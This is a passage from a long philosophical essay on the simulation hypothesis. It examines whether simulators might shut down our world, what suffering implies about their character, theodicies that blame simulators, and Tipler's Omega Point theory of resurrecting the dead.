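Greene's warning about termination starts from this multiplication. Every computation inside a simulation ultimately runs on a computer at the basement level, the world that nobody is simulating. A computer that tried to simulate itself in full, including its own simulation, would never finish. Programmers today usually kill a program that is stuck in an endless loop. Simulators could instead rewrite their simulated people so that they never wanted to build such computers, but that would ruin many kinds of research. Historians studying the causes of the First World War, for example, might run thousands of slightly different versions of 1914, and they would learn little if they had also altered human nature. So Greene thinks simulators might well terminate any simulation that is about to start its own.

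He then asks us to imagine a computer scientist, Margaret, writing a program that will run millions of simulations of her own past life. The people in them can't tell that they are simulated. To prevent simulations within simulations, the program terminates any simulated Margaret who decides to run the program, and lets the others live out a natural lifespan. Margaret finishes the program and is about to press the button. She would love to see the results, but if she is one of the simulated Margarets, pressing the button will kill her.

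Greene gives a value of 1 to running the program at the basement level, −1 to running it inside a simulation, and 0 to not running it. Let q be the probability that Margaret is simulated, given that she presses the button. Then the expected value of pressing it is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

which is negative whenever q is more than a half. And q is very high. The simulated Margarets have the same reasons as the real one, so if she presses the button, the real Margaret probably did too. If that produced a million simulations, only one Margaret in a million and one is real, and the expected value is about −0.999998. She shouldn't press it.

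Greene deliberately made the results as valuable to Margaret as her death would be bad. If death is instead L times as bad as the results are good, pressing the button is a mistake whenever the probability q is more than 1/(1 + L). With L at 1,000, a probability of 0.1% is enough to make pressing it a mistake. Greene compares this with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. If physicists had found even a 0.001% chance that it would destroy the world, only extraordinary benefits would have justified switching it on.

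This calculation uses evidential decision theory, under which you choose the action that would be the best news about your situation. Under causal decision theory, you consider only what your action would cause. Pressing the button can't change whether Margaret is simulated, but her choice still affects what she believes. If she expects to refrain, she can infer that the real Margaret refrained too, so she is probably real and pressing is safe. But if she then expects to press, she can infer that she is probably simulated and that pressing is deadly. Some causal decision theorists think she has no stable answer. Greene thinks pressing is intuitively irrational on any theory.

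If Margaret refuses, she can conclude that she is probably real, because a real Margaret who reasoned the same way would never have run any simulations. Greene applies this reasoning to civilisations. If his model fits our case, we should believe that we are not simulated, and refuse to create ancestor simulations if we ever get the chance.

By the same reasoning, simulators who plan to terminate nested simulations gain evidence that their own simulators plan to do the same to them, which gives them a selfish reason to reconsider. But Greene advises against running the simulations at all, and following that advice wouldn't save anyone already in one. If we have simulators, they either didn't accept his argument or found a way around it.

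### Would it restrain simulators unlike us?

Margaret's choice is evidence about her simulator because her simulator is another Margaret. Turchin and colleagues think that our simulator, if we have one, is more likely to be an alien civilisation than our own descendants. For example, aliens might simulate many civilisations to find out why they can't see any others, and their decisions could be unrelated to ours.

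Suppose that of every 100 worlds like ours, one is real, 49 are simulations run by beings who decide as we do, and 50 are simulations run by aliens. If we resolve never to run ancestor simulations, we can infer that the 49 don't exist. But 50 of the remaining 51 are still simulations, so we would learn almost nothing about whether we are real. Greene allows for simulators who are irrational or don't mind dying, and says they would strengthen our reasons for refusing, because we could no longer assume that refusing meant we were real. His advice to us is right, since refusing might keep us below whatever limit the simulators have set, but it does nothing to restrain the aliens.

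The possibility that the aliens are simulated themselves would give them a reason to spare us only if they thought their simulators made decisions the same way they did. Turchin and colleagues grant that creators we know nothing about might use the same decision logic as us. In a large enough universe, however, some risk-takers would run simulations anyway, and anyone living in a simulation is in one that somebody was willing to run.

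Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, disputes another step, the claim by both Greene and Bostrom that if you are about to run ancestor simulations, you should become confident that you are in one. Thomas imagines a real world that runs 100 simulations, each of which runs 100 more that run none. All but one of the 10,101 worlds are simulated, so before you learn anything about your world, the odds that you are simulated are 10,100 to 1. If you then discover that your world is running simulations, you must be in the real world or one of the 100 directly below it, and the odds fall to 100 to 1. You should still think you're simulated, but you should be less sure of it than before.

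This doesn't rescue Margaret, because she knows that anyone simulating her is a Margaret who finished the program. We don't know anything like that about our simulators. Thomas also shows that we can take seriously the possibility that we are simulated without having seen any simulations. Suppose that, if we are real, there is a 90% chance that nobody ever simulates people like us and a 10% chance that there will be 100 simulated people for each real one. The expected ratio is then 10 to 1, and if we have no other relevant evidence, the odds that we are simulated are at least as high. Thomas therefore weakens the claim that running simulations would be a warning sign, but gives us more reason to think Greene's danger might be real.

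If simulators shut down nested simulations as soon as they start, a civilisation whose simulations have run for a year has good evidence that it is real or that its simulators are tolerant, so Greene's argument gives it much less reason to fear for itself. The argument is strongest before the first simulation starts, when there are no simulated minds to protect.

### Could we get ourselves switched off by finding out?

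Greene extends his warning to experiments that test whether we are simulated. The physicists Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage have suggested looking for traces of a grid-like structure of space in the most energetic cosmic rays. Greene compares this to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. We would learn little if we found no traces, since a good simulation could hide them, but the simulators might switch us off if we did find them. A civilisation that discovered it was simulated might behave differently from a real one, and simulators studying ordinary history would then have no use for it.

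Other philosophers have replied that such a discovery probably wouldn't change ordinary history much. People would still face wars and climate change, and billions already believe that somebody created the world. The simulators might also be unsure whether they are simulated themselves, and so be very interested in what happens to a civilisation that finds out. They might even get rid of simulations that seemed unlikely ever to find out. If we don't know whether they would prefer us to find out, caution gives us as much reason to run the experiment as to avoid it.

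I find this more convincing than Greene's warning, at least about experiments. People had discussed the simulation argument openly for well over a decade when Turchin and colleagues wrote, and they took our survival as evidence that simulators tolerate the idea. They admit the evidence is weak, because civilisations terminated for discussing it couldn't report that.

### Ending the world and keeping the people

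Turchin and colleagues make an exception for simulations meant to resurrect the dead. Such a simulation would eventually end, but the people in it would move to an afterlife when they died and later join the simulators' world. Turchin and colleagues suggest that humanity should allow simulations of past minds only if somebody saves those minds when the simulation ends.

Greene also considers the possibility that our simulators might upload us to paradise, and might even feel morally obliged to, but he compares the idea to "speculative theology". Moral beliefs differ so widely among humans that he sees no reliable way to predict those of posthumans. Jenkins looked for clues in the ethics of medical research, but Greene doubts that such trends could rule out the risk of being switched off. His doubts are a good reason not to risk the world on the assumption that we would be rescued, though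 the optimistic view requires only that a rescue be likely.

Moving a simulation's inhabitants to an afterlife would at least be practical. Greene distinguishes nested simulations, which can multiply without limit, from large programs that need a fixed and predictable amount of computing. An afterlife could be the second kind if its inhabitants couldn't start simulations of their own. Turchin and colleagues add that it could run slowly to reduce the load. A simulator who had finished their research, or wanted to stop us from building simulations, could therefore shut down our world without killing anyone in it. They would have to reserve some computing power for us, ideally before starting the simulation.

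## What does the suffering in our world imply about possible simulators?

Simulators who cared enough to rescue us at the end of the world would presumably also care what happened to us before then. The philosopher Barry Dainton, in *Natural evil* (2018), cites an estimate that cancer kills about 80,000 children a year. He also mentions that elephants rarely get cancer and have twenty copies of a gene that suppresses tumours, whereas humans have one. Simulators able to program a world could have given humans twenty copies too.

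Theologians call this difficulty the problem of evil. If God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, it is hard to see why children get cancer, or why an earthquake killed thousands of people in Lisbon in 1755. Facal asks the same question about simulators. They would have almost complete power over a world they had programmed. They would also know nearly everything that happened there, since a simulation nobody could inspect would be useless for research or entertainment. If they let the suffering continue anyway, they are apparently not very good.

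Schwitzgebel thinks anyone able to create a world could probably adjust it, so he doubts that well-meaning simulators would be unable to intervene. Giving Hitler a heart attack, for example, would have looked natural and might have prevented enormous atrocities. He infers that our simulators, if we have any, seem to be cruel or at best grossly irresponsible. That would make our world worse than one with the same suffering from natural forces alone, just as it is worse for a child to die of neglect than in an unforeseeable accident.

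### Facal's argument that we are not simulated

Facal draws a more cheerful conclusion. He thinks simulators would be good, so the suffering is evidence that we don't have any. His argument has three premises:

1. Only collaborative and cooperative civilisations can make simulations.
2. Such civilisations will be benevolent, and their moral circle will probably have widened far enough to include conscious simulated beings.
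3. Benevolent simulators probably won't inflict widespread suffering on the people they simulate.

Since our world contains widespread suffering, we are probably not in a simulation.

Facal treats the first premise as obvious, and it is plausible that building the necessary computers requires a large and fairly peaceful economy. But people can use machines they could never have built, such as games consoles, so the person running a simulation need not be cooperative.

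The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Cooperation breaks down among people who keep hurting one another, so a cooperative species needs some altruistic habits, such as returning favours and caring about its members' reputations. Facal also uses the psychologist Michael Tomasello's idea that a cooperating group splits as it grows into smaller groups that still belong to one tribe, and people keep treating members of the other groups well. Facal expects this concern to spread eventually to beings who don't cooperate at all, and he cites the widening of the human moral circle as proof that it can.

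That last extension is the doubtful part. Members of a tribe still need one another after it splits, but simulators don't need the people they simulate, and humans' treatment of animals has been mixed at best.

Facal considers several ways a mostly good civilisation might still produce a world like ours. For example, the simulators might be unable to interfere after setting the starting conditions. He answers that decent simulators would include an automatic stop to end the simulation if the suffering became unbearable, though he concedes that our world may not have reached that threshold. This reply should worry optimists, because it implies that the kindest simulators might be the most likely to end our simulation.

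A cruel individual in a decent society might also be running our world in secret. Facal replies that one person probably wouldn't have the resources to simulate a whole universe. But optimists argue that sparing us would take almost nothing, because a world like ours uses only a tiny share of an advanced civilisation's computing power. If so, a lone hobbyist might well be able to run one. Optimists who use Facal's reply therefore weaken their own argument.

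Or time might pass much faster for us than for the simulators. If a thousand of our years take one of their seconds, they may not have had a chance to notice the Black Death, let alone stop it. Facal replies that all these stories add details to the simulation hypothesis, and that every added detail makes a hypothesis less probable. He asks whether it is more likely that cruel people are simulating us or that nobody is.

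He is right about each story alone, but there are many such stories, and only one has to be true. He also leaves out how many simulations there are. A rare type of simulator could still account for most worlds like ours if each simulator of that type ran enough such worlds.

### Would people who had abolished suffering bring it back?

David Pearce reaches a similar conclusion without the premise about cooperation. He wants humanity to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life, and he predicts that nobody who had achieved this would ever undo it. On HedWeb, he answers the objection that if we live in an ancestor simulation, our descendants must either have kept suffering or brought it back.

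Pearce thinks "running an ancestor simulation" sounds acceptable only because the phrase is bland. An accurate simulation of the twentieth century would have to include Auschwitz, with conscious victims. Today we would arrest anyone who proposed to re-enact a massacre with real victims and called it historical research.

He takes seriously the reply that most people are glad to be alive, so simulators might consider our lives worth the pain. He answers that the same computers could run a paradise. We look after children with genetic diseases, but we don't deliberately create more of them when we could have healthy children instead. Lyons (2013), in *Abolition and the Simulation Argument*, goes further and asks whether a civilisation that shared Pearce's philosophy would be obliged to create as many happy simulated people as possible, perhaps immortal ones, to reduce the proportion of suffering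 in the universe.

Critics may say that we know nothing about what posthumans would want, but Pearce replies that we would then have no reason to expect them to run ancestor simulations. The idea appeals to some humans of the early twenty-first century, and posthumans could do an immense range of other things. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims that posthuman motives are unfathomable but feels sure that posthumans would be curious about us.

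Pearce goes too far, however, when he calls the existence of suffering strong evidence that our descendants will never run conscious ancestor simulations. An accurate simulation would contain the same suffering as the original history, so we would see suffering whether or not we were simulated. The moral argument that kind people would refuse to run such a simulation does support his conclusion, but only for descendants who are kind.

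### The simulators who would remain

Even if Facal and Pearce are right about good civilisations, others might still be simulating us. Turchin and colleagues argue that if benevolent civilisations abstained, the remaining simulators would be more or less indifferent to human suffering, or worse.

Suppose that, if nobody had moral objections, there would be 100,000 simulated worlds for every real world like ours, each with about as many people. The chance that we are simulated would then be 100,000/100,001, or 99.999%. Now suppose that good civilisations would have run 99% of those simulations but refuse to because of the suffering. That leaves 1,000 simulations, none of them run by a good civilisation, and the chance that we are simulated falls only to 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%.

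More generally, let N be the number of simulations per real world that civilisations would run without moral objections, and let a be the share of them that good civilisations refuse to run. The chance that we are simulated is then

N(1 − a) / (N(1 − a) + 1)

The table gives the result for two values of N. The smaller value, 100, comes from David Chalmers's illustrative numbers, which Facal quotes.

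| Simulations per real world without refusals | Nobody refuses | 90% never run | 99% never run | 99.999% never run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 91% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 50% |

Facal says he can't tell how much his argument lowers the chance that we are simulated, and the table shows why. If there would otherwise be 100 simulations per real world, a 99% refusal rate lowers the chance to about 50%. With 100,000, the same refusal rate makes almost no difference. Bostrom expects the number to be enormous, so on his assumptions Facal's argument would lower the chance much only if nearly every advanced civilisation refused to run simulations and stopped its own hobbyists from running them. If many of our potential simulators are aliens, as Turchin and colleagues believe, species with nothing in common would all have to refuse.

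The effect on the simulators' likely character is much larger. If the good civilisations in the example did not refuse, they would run 99,000 of the 100,000 simulations, and anyone in a simulation would have a 99% chance of having a good simulator. Because they refuse, that chance falls to zero. Moral progress can therefore make it slightly less likely that we are simulated while making any simulators we do have much more dangerous. This can happen without any civilisation becoming crueller, because good civilisations stop creating people like us while indifferent ones continue.

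Less moral progress wouldn't help us either, because indifferent civilisations would then run all 100,000 simulations. We would be safest if most civilisations were good and still simulated worlds like ours, but Facal and Pearce think good civilisations wouldn't.

This undermines the step from "advanced civilisations are usually good" to "our simulators are probably good". But simulators who tolerate suffering would not necessarily be willing to kill us. People who make wildlife films let lions eat zebras, but few would poison the herd when they finished filming. The suffering in our world shows that any simulators we have don't intervene much, at least in ways we can recognise. It doesn't show whether they would end the simulation, although indifference to our pain would be a bad sign.

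### Could good simulators allow it?

A few exceptions among the good civilisations would change the odds considerably. If they had an adequate reason to run 1% of their 99,000 simulations, 990 worlds would have kind simulators and 1,000 would have indifferent ones. Anyone in a simulation would then have an almost even chance of having a kind simulator.

Our world may contain less pain than it seems to. According to Facal, Bostrom has suggested that simulators might have given us false memories of suffering, although anyone currently in pain can rule this out for that pain. Facal adds that dwelling on a bad memory can itself hurt, and that simulators would have no obvious reason to implant such memories.

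Turchin and colleagues suggest a version with a clearer purpose, in which a benevolent AI could simulate the past but switch off people's consciousness whenever their pain passed a certain threshold. They would go on behaving normally and would later remember the pain, so history would unfold as it should without anyone feeling the worst of it. A mild headache doesn't refute this, because the threshold may be higher. If you are in agony, you can refute it for yourself but can't prove it false to anyone else, since an unconscious body would scream in the same way. There is also no evidence that the idea is true. Even if it were, we would still suffer grief, dread and traumatic memories, unless the AI removed those as well.

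Turchin and colleagues also suggest that a good AI might deliberately run so many worlds like ours that most people with experiences like ours would be in its care, not in the care of an evil AI. They question whether this is feasible or desirable. If the pain in those worlds were real, the AI would be multiplying the suffering it wanted to protect people from, so switching off pain could make the plan less awful.

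The past might also be partly fake. Schwitzgebel points out that a simulation could contain a single city, or could have started ten years ago with history books and fossils already in place, in which case nobody died in the First World War. Philosophy Bear, in *Theodicy and the simulation hypothesis*, notes that any particular horror we hold against our simulators may never have happened. This would weaken the case against them, but it wouldn't excuse the cancers that people have now. It would also mean that many of the people we hope they will spare never existed.

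#### Lives worth living

Philosophy Bear tries a lower standard, by which a good person is someone who doesn't cause others substantial harm without a strong enough justification. He imagines a simulator who asks whether you would prefer never to have existed. If you say no, she explains that her computing budget is for a particular project and that she would lose it if she created paradise instead. You could have had this life or none, so she hasn't wronged you.

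Her defence is reasonable for people whose lives are good overall. It doesn't work for a child who dies at three after a painful illness, unless the child gets something more later. Philosophy Bear suggests she might simulate the most miserable lives only sparsely, or provide an afterlife for people who would otherwise have been better off not existing. The budget is also suspicious. If her civilisation will pay for a world with our diseases but not for a happier one, her defence shifts the blame from her to her employers.

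He also considers a simulator who wants to create as many different happy people as possible. After running all the blissful lives that are distinct enough to be worth having, this simulator might move on to people who have harder lives and then go to a pleasant afterlife. Philosophy Bear wonders whether anyone with a galaxy's worth of computers would run out of blissful lives.

A rough calculation suggests that a simulator would not run out of blissful lives to create before ours. He cites Chalmers's claim that a kilogram of matter could simulate a century of life for ten billion people. A galaxy with 1.5 trillion times the mass of the Sun has about 3 × 10⁴² kilograms, so it could simulate about 3 × 10⁵² such lives. But just 175 independent yes-or-no differences between people, such as whether someone likes music or has a sister, give more combinations than that. A simulator would run out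 only if most of those differences counted for very little.

#### Compensation and consent

An afterlife could make almost anyone's existence good overall, since eighty bad years are few compared with a million good ones. But compensating someone for an avoidable harm doesn't justify it. If you break a stranger's arm and then give him a house, he may be better off than before, but you still shouldn't have broken his arm. Simulators who could have put people straight into the afterlife would need a reason to make them live the eighty years first. Philosophy Bear suggests that there may be no practical way to create a rich human personality without simulating the life that formed it. Even if he is right, that doesn't seem to explain why the life would need to include bone cancer.

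People can agree to hardship, and Philosophy Bear raises the possibility that we consented to live here and have forgotten, or that we would consent if somebody explained the full situation to us. Dainton describes how the first could happen. You might be a child in a twenty-second-century history lesson, spending a few hours as an ordinary person of our time through a device connected to your brain. You wouldn't remember your real life until the lesson ended.

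A simulation that serves as a lesson would be fairly harmless if the lesson was short and you had chosen to take it. It would also be a reason for optimism, because the end of the simulation would only be the end of the lesson. But this requires you to have a real brain outside the simulation. Someone who exists only in the simulation couldn't have agreed beforehand, and hypothetical consent is a weak excuse when the simulator could have asked people as soon as they were old enough to answer.

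#### A greater good outside

The simulators might be making us suffer for something more important in their own world. Facal's example is learning how to prevent a pandemic. He replies that they could have used simulated people who weren't conscious, and that it is more probable that we aren't simulated. His first reply may fail if a detailed simulation of a brain is automatically conscious, as Chalmers thinks.

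Gualeni (2021), in *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, assumes that simulators are morally as well as technologically advanced, and looks for explanations of suffering that fit this assumption. He sets aside cruel or careless simulators, partly because he finds that possibility sterile and hopeless. Since he chose to exclude them, his paper is not evidence that such simulators are rare.

Gualeni thinks that if the simulators couldn't fully predict or control events, they might have run our world to gain knowledge, judging that the benefits outweighed the suffering. He notes that people justify intensive farming and medical experiments on animals in similar ways. He finds some consolation in the idea that our suffering would then have served a purpose. But important research does little for the laboratory mice used in it, and simulators who used us this way would have no obvious reason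 to keep us once they had their results.

Ours might also be the first simulation in which beings who matter morally have appeared. The simulators might not have expected us and might now regard switching us off as genocide. For an optimist, this is the most attractive of the excuses, because it explains the suffering and gives the simulators a reason to spare us. But a good civilisation can make this mistake only once, so indifferent civilisations could still run most of the simulated worlds. Suppose that 990 good civilisations each run one such world and then stop, while ten indifferent ones run 1,000 each. Good simulators then run only 990 of the 10,990 simulated worlds, or 9%, although 99% of the civilisations are good.

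Gualeni also considers simulators who compute a whole history at once, as a timeless object. They couldn't inspect it until it was complete, and by then it would contain all our experiences. Changing it would only create a different history.

Gualeni thinks that if the simulators do have complete knowledge and control, our suffering is compatible with their goodness only if they forgot about us. Somebody might have turned off the monitoring software by mistake, for example. He adds that if they found us again, they would probably rewind the simulation to a time before life began, so that nobody had ever suffered, which he calls merciful. His argument assumes that a good simulator would rather erase us than repair our world, and that erasing us would undo pain we had already felt. Neither assumption is obvious, but if the simulators agreed with him, we would be in more danger once they remembered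 us.

### Blaming the simulators to defend God

Some philosophers of religion have used the idea of simulators to explain why God would allow natural disasters and disease. Many theists explain murder and torture by saying that God gave people free will, which is valuable even though they sometimes misuse it. This doesn't explain earthquakes, which no human chose. But if simulators designed our world, theists can say that the simulators misused their free will by including earthquakes and disease.

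Facal reports that Dustin Crummett, who defends this approach, calls it a subsumption theodicy. A theodicy is an account of why a good God would permit evil, and this kind treats apparently natural evils as the work of free creatures. *The Omission Theodicy* (2025) groups it with older accounts that blame fallen angels or the sins of the first humans. Blaming simulators has some advantages over both. Animals suffered for hundreds of millions of years before any human could have sinned, and Dainton argues that science has left little room for demons to cause earthquakes. Simulators would have written the laws that move the Earth's plates, so they wouldn't need to interfere with the plates to cause earthquakes.

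The philosopher David Kyle Johnson (2011), in *Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, argues that theists are committed to explaining natural evil by the hypothesis that we live in a simulation. Johnson (2012), in *The Simulation Hypothesis and the problem of natural evil, part IV*, supports this with an analogy. If you were certain that a man named Caleb could never do anything terrible, but there was evidence that he had murdered a baby, you would conclude that somebody else did it, rather than that murdering babies is acceptable. Theists who are certain that God is good should likewise conclude that someone else designed a world with earthquakes in it, and Johnson thinks the designer is most likely a computer programmer.

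Johnson expects theists to dislike this conclusion, and he doesn't offer it as a defence of religion. He wants them to stop assuming that they have solved the problem of natural evil. They could avoid the conclusion by arguing that a world without natural disasters is impossible, but then heaven would be impossible too. If they argued instead that free will and moral behaviour depend on such dangers, heaven would have neither, and Johnson thinks it would then hardly be perfect. One of his readers replied that heaven rewards choices people have already made, so it may not need the dangers of a world where people are still choosing.

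Another reader asked why God would let a programmer create so much misery, since a sensible parent gives children only as much freedom as they can handle. Johnson partly sympathises, because he doubts that free will excuses God even for ordinary crimes. Dainton, who is more favourable to the theist, points out that the laws of nature already permit technologies that cause enormous suffering, such as the atomic bomb, so a God who allows those might allow simulations too. He concedes that simulations could contain far more people, but thinks most of them might have lives well worth living.

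Dainton also argues that for a convinced theist, the suffering makes it almost certain that we are simulated, even if our descendants are unlikely to run many simulations. Facal concludes from the same suffering that we are probably not simulated. They disagree because they begin with different assumptions about the world outside any simulation. If a perfectly good God made that world, diseases like ours would be very surprising in it, so their existence suggests that we are in a simulation. If nobody designed it, evolution would produce such diseases, and they would be surprising only in a simulation run by someone good. Someone who is unsure about both God and the simulators can't treat the suffering as clear evidence for or against our being simulated.

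Neither conclusion helps an optimist who believes we have kind simulators. Facal's argument implies that we have none, and the free-will explanation works only if they have done something wrong. That explanation is of little use to Lincoln Cannon, for example, who expects our creators to be more compassionate than we are.

Dainton mentions one less discreditable motive. Our world might be an experiment by humans who want to learn how a world could resemble ours but contain far fewer natural evils. Our suffering might then eventually help somebody, but probably only people in a later version of the world.

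## Would benevolent descendants bring back the dead?

If simulators learned from our suffering and built a better world, children who had already died of cancer in this one would gain nothing. The most ambitious optimists think our descendants will help those children too, by bringing them back to life. Our descendants would have to want to restore each child and have enough information to do it.

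The idea that engineers might raise the dead goes back to Nikolai Fedorov, a librarian in nineteenth-century Moscow. He believed that people owe their lives to their ancestors and have a duty to repay them by using science to resurrect them all. In *Technological Resurrection Concepts From Fedorov to Quantum Archeology*, Prisco (2015) says that Fedorov combined a patriarchal Christianity with a practical faith in engineering, and that his ideas later gave the Russian space programme some of its mystique. But this duty would lead our descendants to resurrect the dead only if they recognised it.

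In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec imagined superintelligent archaeologists who could work out from surviving traces what long-dead people had been like, and then simulate them. Turchin and Chernyakov list other ways to revive the dead in *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*. The best known is cryonics, the freezing of bodies or brains. They acknowledge that none is possible today.

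In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Jürgen Schmidhuber says that to bring someone back, we need only record the features that define her, such as the connections in her brain, and load them into a big enough computer. But nobody made such a recording of any of the roughly 100 billion people who have died.

### A computer that needs no records

Frank Tipler's solution is a computer so powerful that it can manage without records. His Omega Point theory starts from the assumption that the universe will one day stop expanding and collapse. As it collapses it gets hotter, which makes computing harder, because the minimum energy needed to store a bit of information permanently rises with the temperature. If life has power P available at temperature T, the total information it can process is proportional to

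∫ (P/T) dt

taken from now until the end of time. Tipler argued in 1989 that this total can be infinite even though the end arrives after a finite number of years. A universe that shrinks faster in one direction than in another is also hotter in some directions than in others. Life could draw energy from the difference, as a steam engine does from the difference between its boiler and the air outside, and this supply would grow without limit.

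An infinite number of thoughts can fit into a finite time if each is quicker than the last. If the first takes half a second and each one after it takes half as long as the one before, they all fit within a second. No thought is the last one, so life would go on for ever for the people having them.

Most collapsing universes would break up into regions that can no longer signal to one another, and a mind spread across those regions couldn't survive. Life would therefore have to spread through the whole universe beforehand and steer the collapse so that every region stayed in contact. All paths through space and time would then end at a single point, which Tipler calls the Omega Point and identifies with God.

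With unlimited computing power, descendants could bring back everyone who ever lived without knowing anything about them, by simulating every possible human. In *The Physics of Immortality*, Tipler calculates that a human body can be in at most about 10^(10⁴⁵) different physical states, a number with 10⁴⁵ digits. For everything in the visible universe, the figure is 10^(10¹²³). Both numbers are finite, so they would eventually become a negligible share of a computing capacity that grows forever. The long wait would not matter to the dead. Tipler quotes Isaac Newton's remark that the interval between death and resurrection is "a moment" to those who sleep through it.

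### Why would they bother?

In 1989, Tipler wrote that he could not say whether the Omega Point would choose to simulate us, although he thought its drive for total knowledge seemed to require it. By 1994 he was more confident, and he gave one argument for why those beings would resurrect us and another for why they would keep us afterwards.

The first reason is that future beings would need detailed knowledge of the past to control the collapse, since tiny causes can have enormous effects in a chaotic system. The philosopher John Leslie, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, was unconvinced. He argued that nudging large asteroids onto slightly different courses would be a more practical way to exploit chaos than reconstructing the past in detail. Leslie also noticed that the motive keeps changing. Sometimes the future beings need the knowledge, sometimes they enjoy acquiring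 it, and sometimes they want to make up for our present misery. Only the last would give them a reason to look after us once they had found out what they wanted to know.

Tipler's second argument comes from game theory. Robert Axelrod, and later Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, studied when selfish players do best by cooperating. Suppose two players meet repeatedly. In each round, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. After each round, there is a probability d that they will meet again. If each would respond to cheating by never cooperating again, steady cooperation earns an average total of 3/(1 − d) points. A player who cheats from the start gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation scores higher whenever d is more than a half.

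Tipler says that near the Omega Point, everyone can expect to deal with everyone else infinitely often, so d is close to 1. He concludes that they will probably adopt what he calls "cheap" altruism, treating others well unless the others have just treated them badly. Since keeping the resurrected dead would take such a small share of their resources, they would probably keep us for ever.

The result is different for someone who has nothing to offer and can't retaliate. Suppose keeping her uses a small amount of resources, c, in each round. Over the whole game, that adds up to c/(1 − d) on average. A selfish player gets nothing in return, so he does better by deleting her, whatever the value of d, and he saves more as d approaches 1. Tipler admits in the same passage that the dead can't pay for their immortality or enforce it, which is why the theorems he cites don't cover them.

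His partial answer, citing Axelrod, is that the most efficient way to follow the strategy is to be kind to everybody, provided that kindness takes little effort. A shopkeeper who is polite to all her customers needn't work out which of them will come back. But the habit is useful because it is hard to predict who will return, and beings with almost unlimited computing power would know exactly who could hurt them.

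Tipler also says that those beings would either be immortal or expect somebody to resurrect them. He uses this only to show that they would care about the future, but it suggests a better argument than his. They might all support a rule against deleting the dead, much as workers support pensions because they hope to draw one. Such a rule could protect the powerless, but it could equally well protect only minds as advanced as its makers'.

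He then takes a definition of altruism from the economist Gary Becker, under which Anna is altruistic towards Ben if she cares about Ben's welfare for its own sake and is happier when he is. This describes love well, but it doesn't show that anyone near the Omega Point will love us.

Becker's Rotten Kid Theorem has the same limitation. Suppose a boy can gain £100 by doing something that costs his sister £300, and their father always shares out his money so that the two end up equally well off. Doing this would make the family £200 poorer and leave the boy £100 worse off, so even a nasty boy wouldn't do it. Tipler hopes this could help reform a resurrected Hitler. But the theorem assumes a loving father who controls the money, and the question is whether we will have one.

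Tipler's remarks on animals show how little the small cost settles. He says the computing power would exist to resurrect every cockroach that ever lived, but that there would be no motive to give cockroaches eternal life. Humans are different, he thinks, because with enough memory and time a human mind could solve any solvable problem, whereas a cockroach with extra memory would only repeat itself. This is a real difference, but he has simply assumed that his far-future beings will care about it. They might regard our limitations as he regards a cockroach's. (Pets, he adds, will come back because their owners want them.)

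### The universe that refused to collapse

Tipler presented his theory as testable physics. Its first prediction was that the universe is closed, which in the standard models of the time meant it would eventually collapse. In 1998, astronomers found that the universe's expansion is speeding up. The philosopher Graham Oppy wrote in *Colonising the Galaxies* in early 1999 that if the prevailing view was right, the evidence ruled out Tipler's theory. Oppy also found it hard to imagine anything living at temperatures that tear protons apart.

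Tipler still defends his theory. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Giulio Prisco quotes Tipler's reply that life will cancel the acceleration as it spreads through the universe. In *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, an interview with Horgan (2024), Tipler says the worst mistake of his life was predicting that the acceleration would come during the collapse rather than before it.

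Tipler also told Horgan that he could now prove the universe must collapse. Stephen Hawking showed that black holes slowly evaporate. If one evaporated completely, Tipler argues, it would destroy information, which quantum mechanics forbids. He concludes that the universe must end before any black hole finishes evaporating, and that in general relativity it can end only by collapsing. He adds that intelligent life must steer the collapse, because otherwise it would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

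The first step is doubtful, because many physicists now think that information escapes in the radiation as a black hole evaporates. The last step is stranger, because the laws of physics don't normally guarantee that anyone will do a difficult job. A later collapse is still conceivable, since whatever is accelerating the universe's expansion might weaken and reverse, but it is too uncertain to rely on.

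Birtel (1995), in *Contributions of Tipler's Omega Point Theory*, defends the project on other grounds. He thinks a universe that ended up without intelligent life would be the strongest imaginable argument for nihilism, and that without resurrection any meaning would rest on the corpses of the persecuted. These are good reasons to hope Tipler is right, but they aren't evidence that he is. Oppy suspects that much of the theory's supposed beauty comes from promising people what they want.

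### Would it be you?

Oppy's deepest objection would apply even in a collapsing universe. He says a computer emulation of a person is a representation with nobody inside it, just as a perfect description of a flesh-and-blood body contains no flesh. David Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips suggests the opposite. It remains unsettled whether a mind is more like a storm, which gets nobody wet when simulated, or a calculation, which is still a calculation when simulated.

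The philosopher Antony Flew objected that even a conscious emulation would be only a replica, and that punishing it for the original person's sins would be as unfair as punishing a man for what his identical twin did. Tipler replies that twins have different memories, whereas a perfect copy would not differ from the original at all. He argues from physics that exact sameness has measurable effects. Mixing a cubic metre of one gas with a cubic metre of another at ordinary pressure can in principle yield enough energy to run a 40-watt bulb for an hour, but if the molecules are exactly alike, it yields none. Tipler concludes that something in the same quantum state as you is you.

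That doesn't follow, because there can be more than one perfect copy. If somebody made two perfect copies of you and gave breakfast to only one, the other would soon be hungry, and they would clearly be two different people. The argument also doesn't cover the resurrection Tipler describes, in which a woman who died at ninety might wake up with the body she had at twenty. He and Moravec would be satisfied if the essential personality were the same, but Oppy doubts that anyone can say precisely what that means.

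Many philosophers since John Locke have thought that survival depends on memory and character. If they are right, a faithful but imperfect copy might be as good as survival. But it would presumably matter that the memories came from your life. Oppy points out that someone produced by generating every possible human would have no causal connection with you.

### What the dead leave behind

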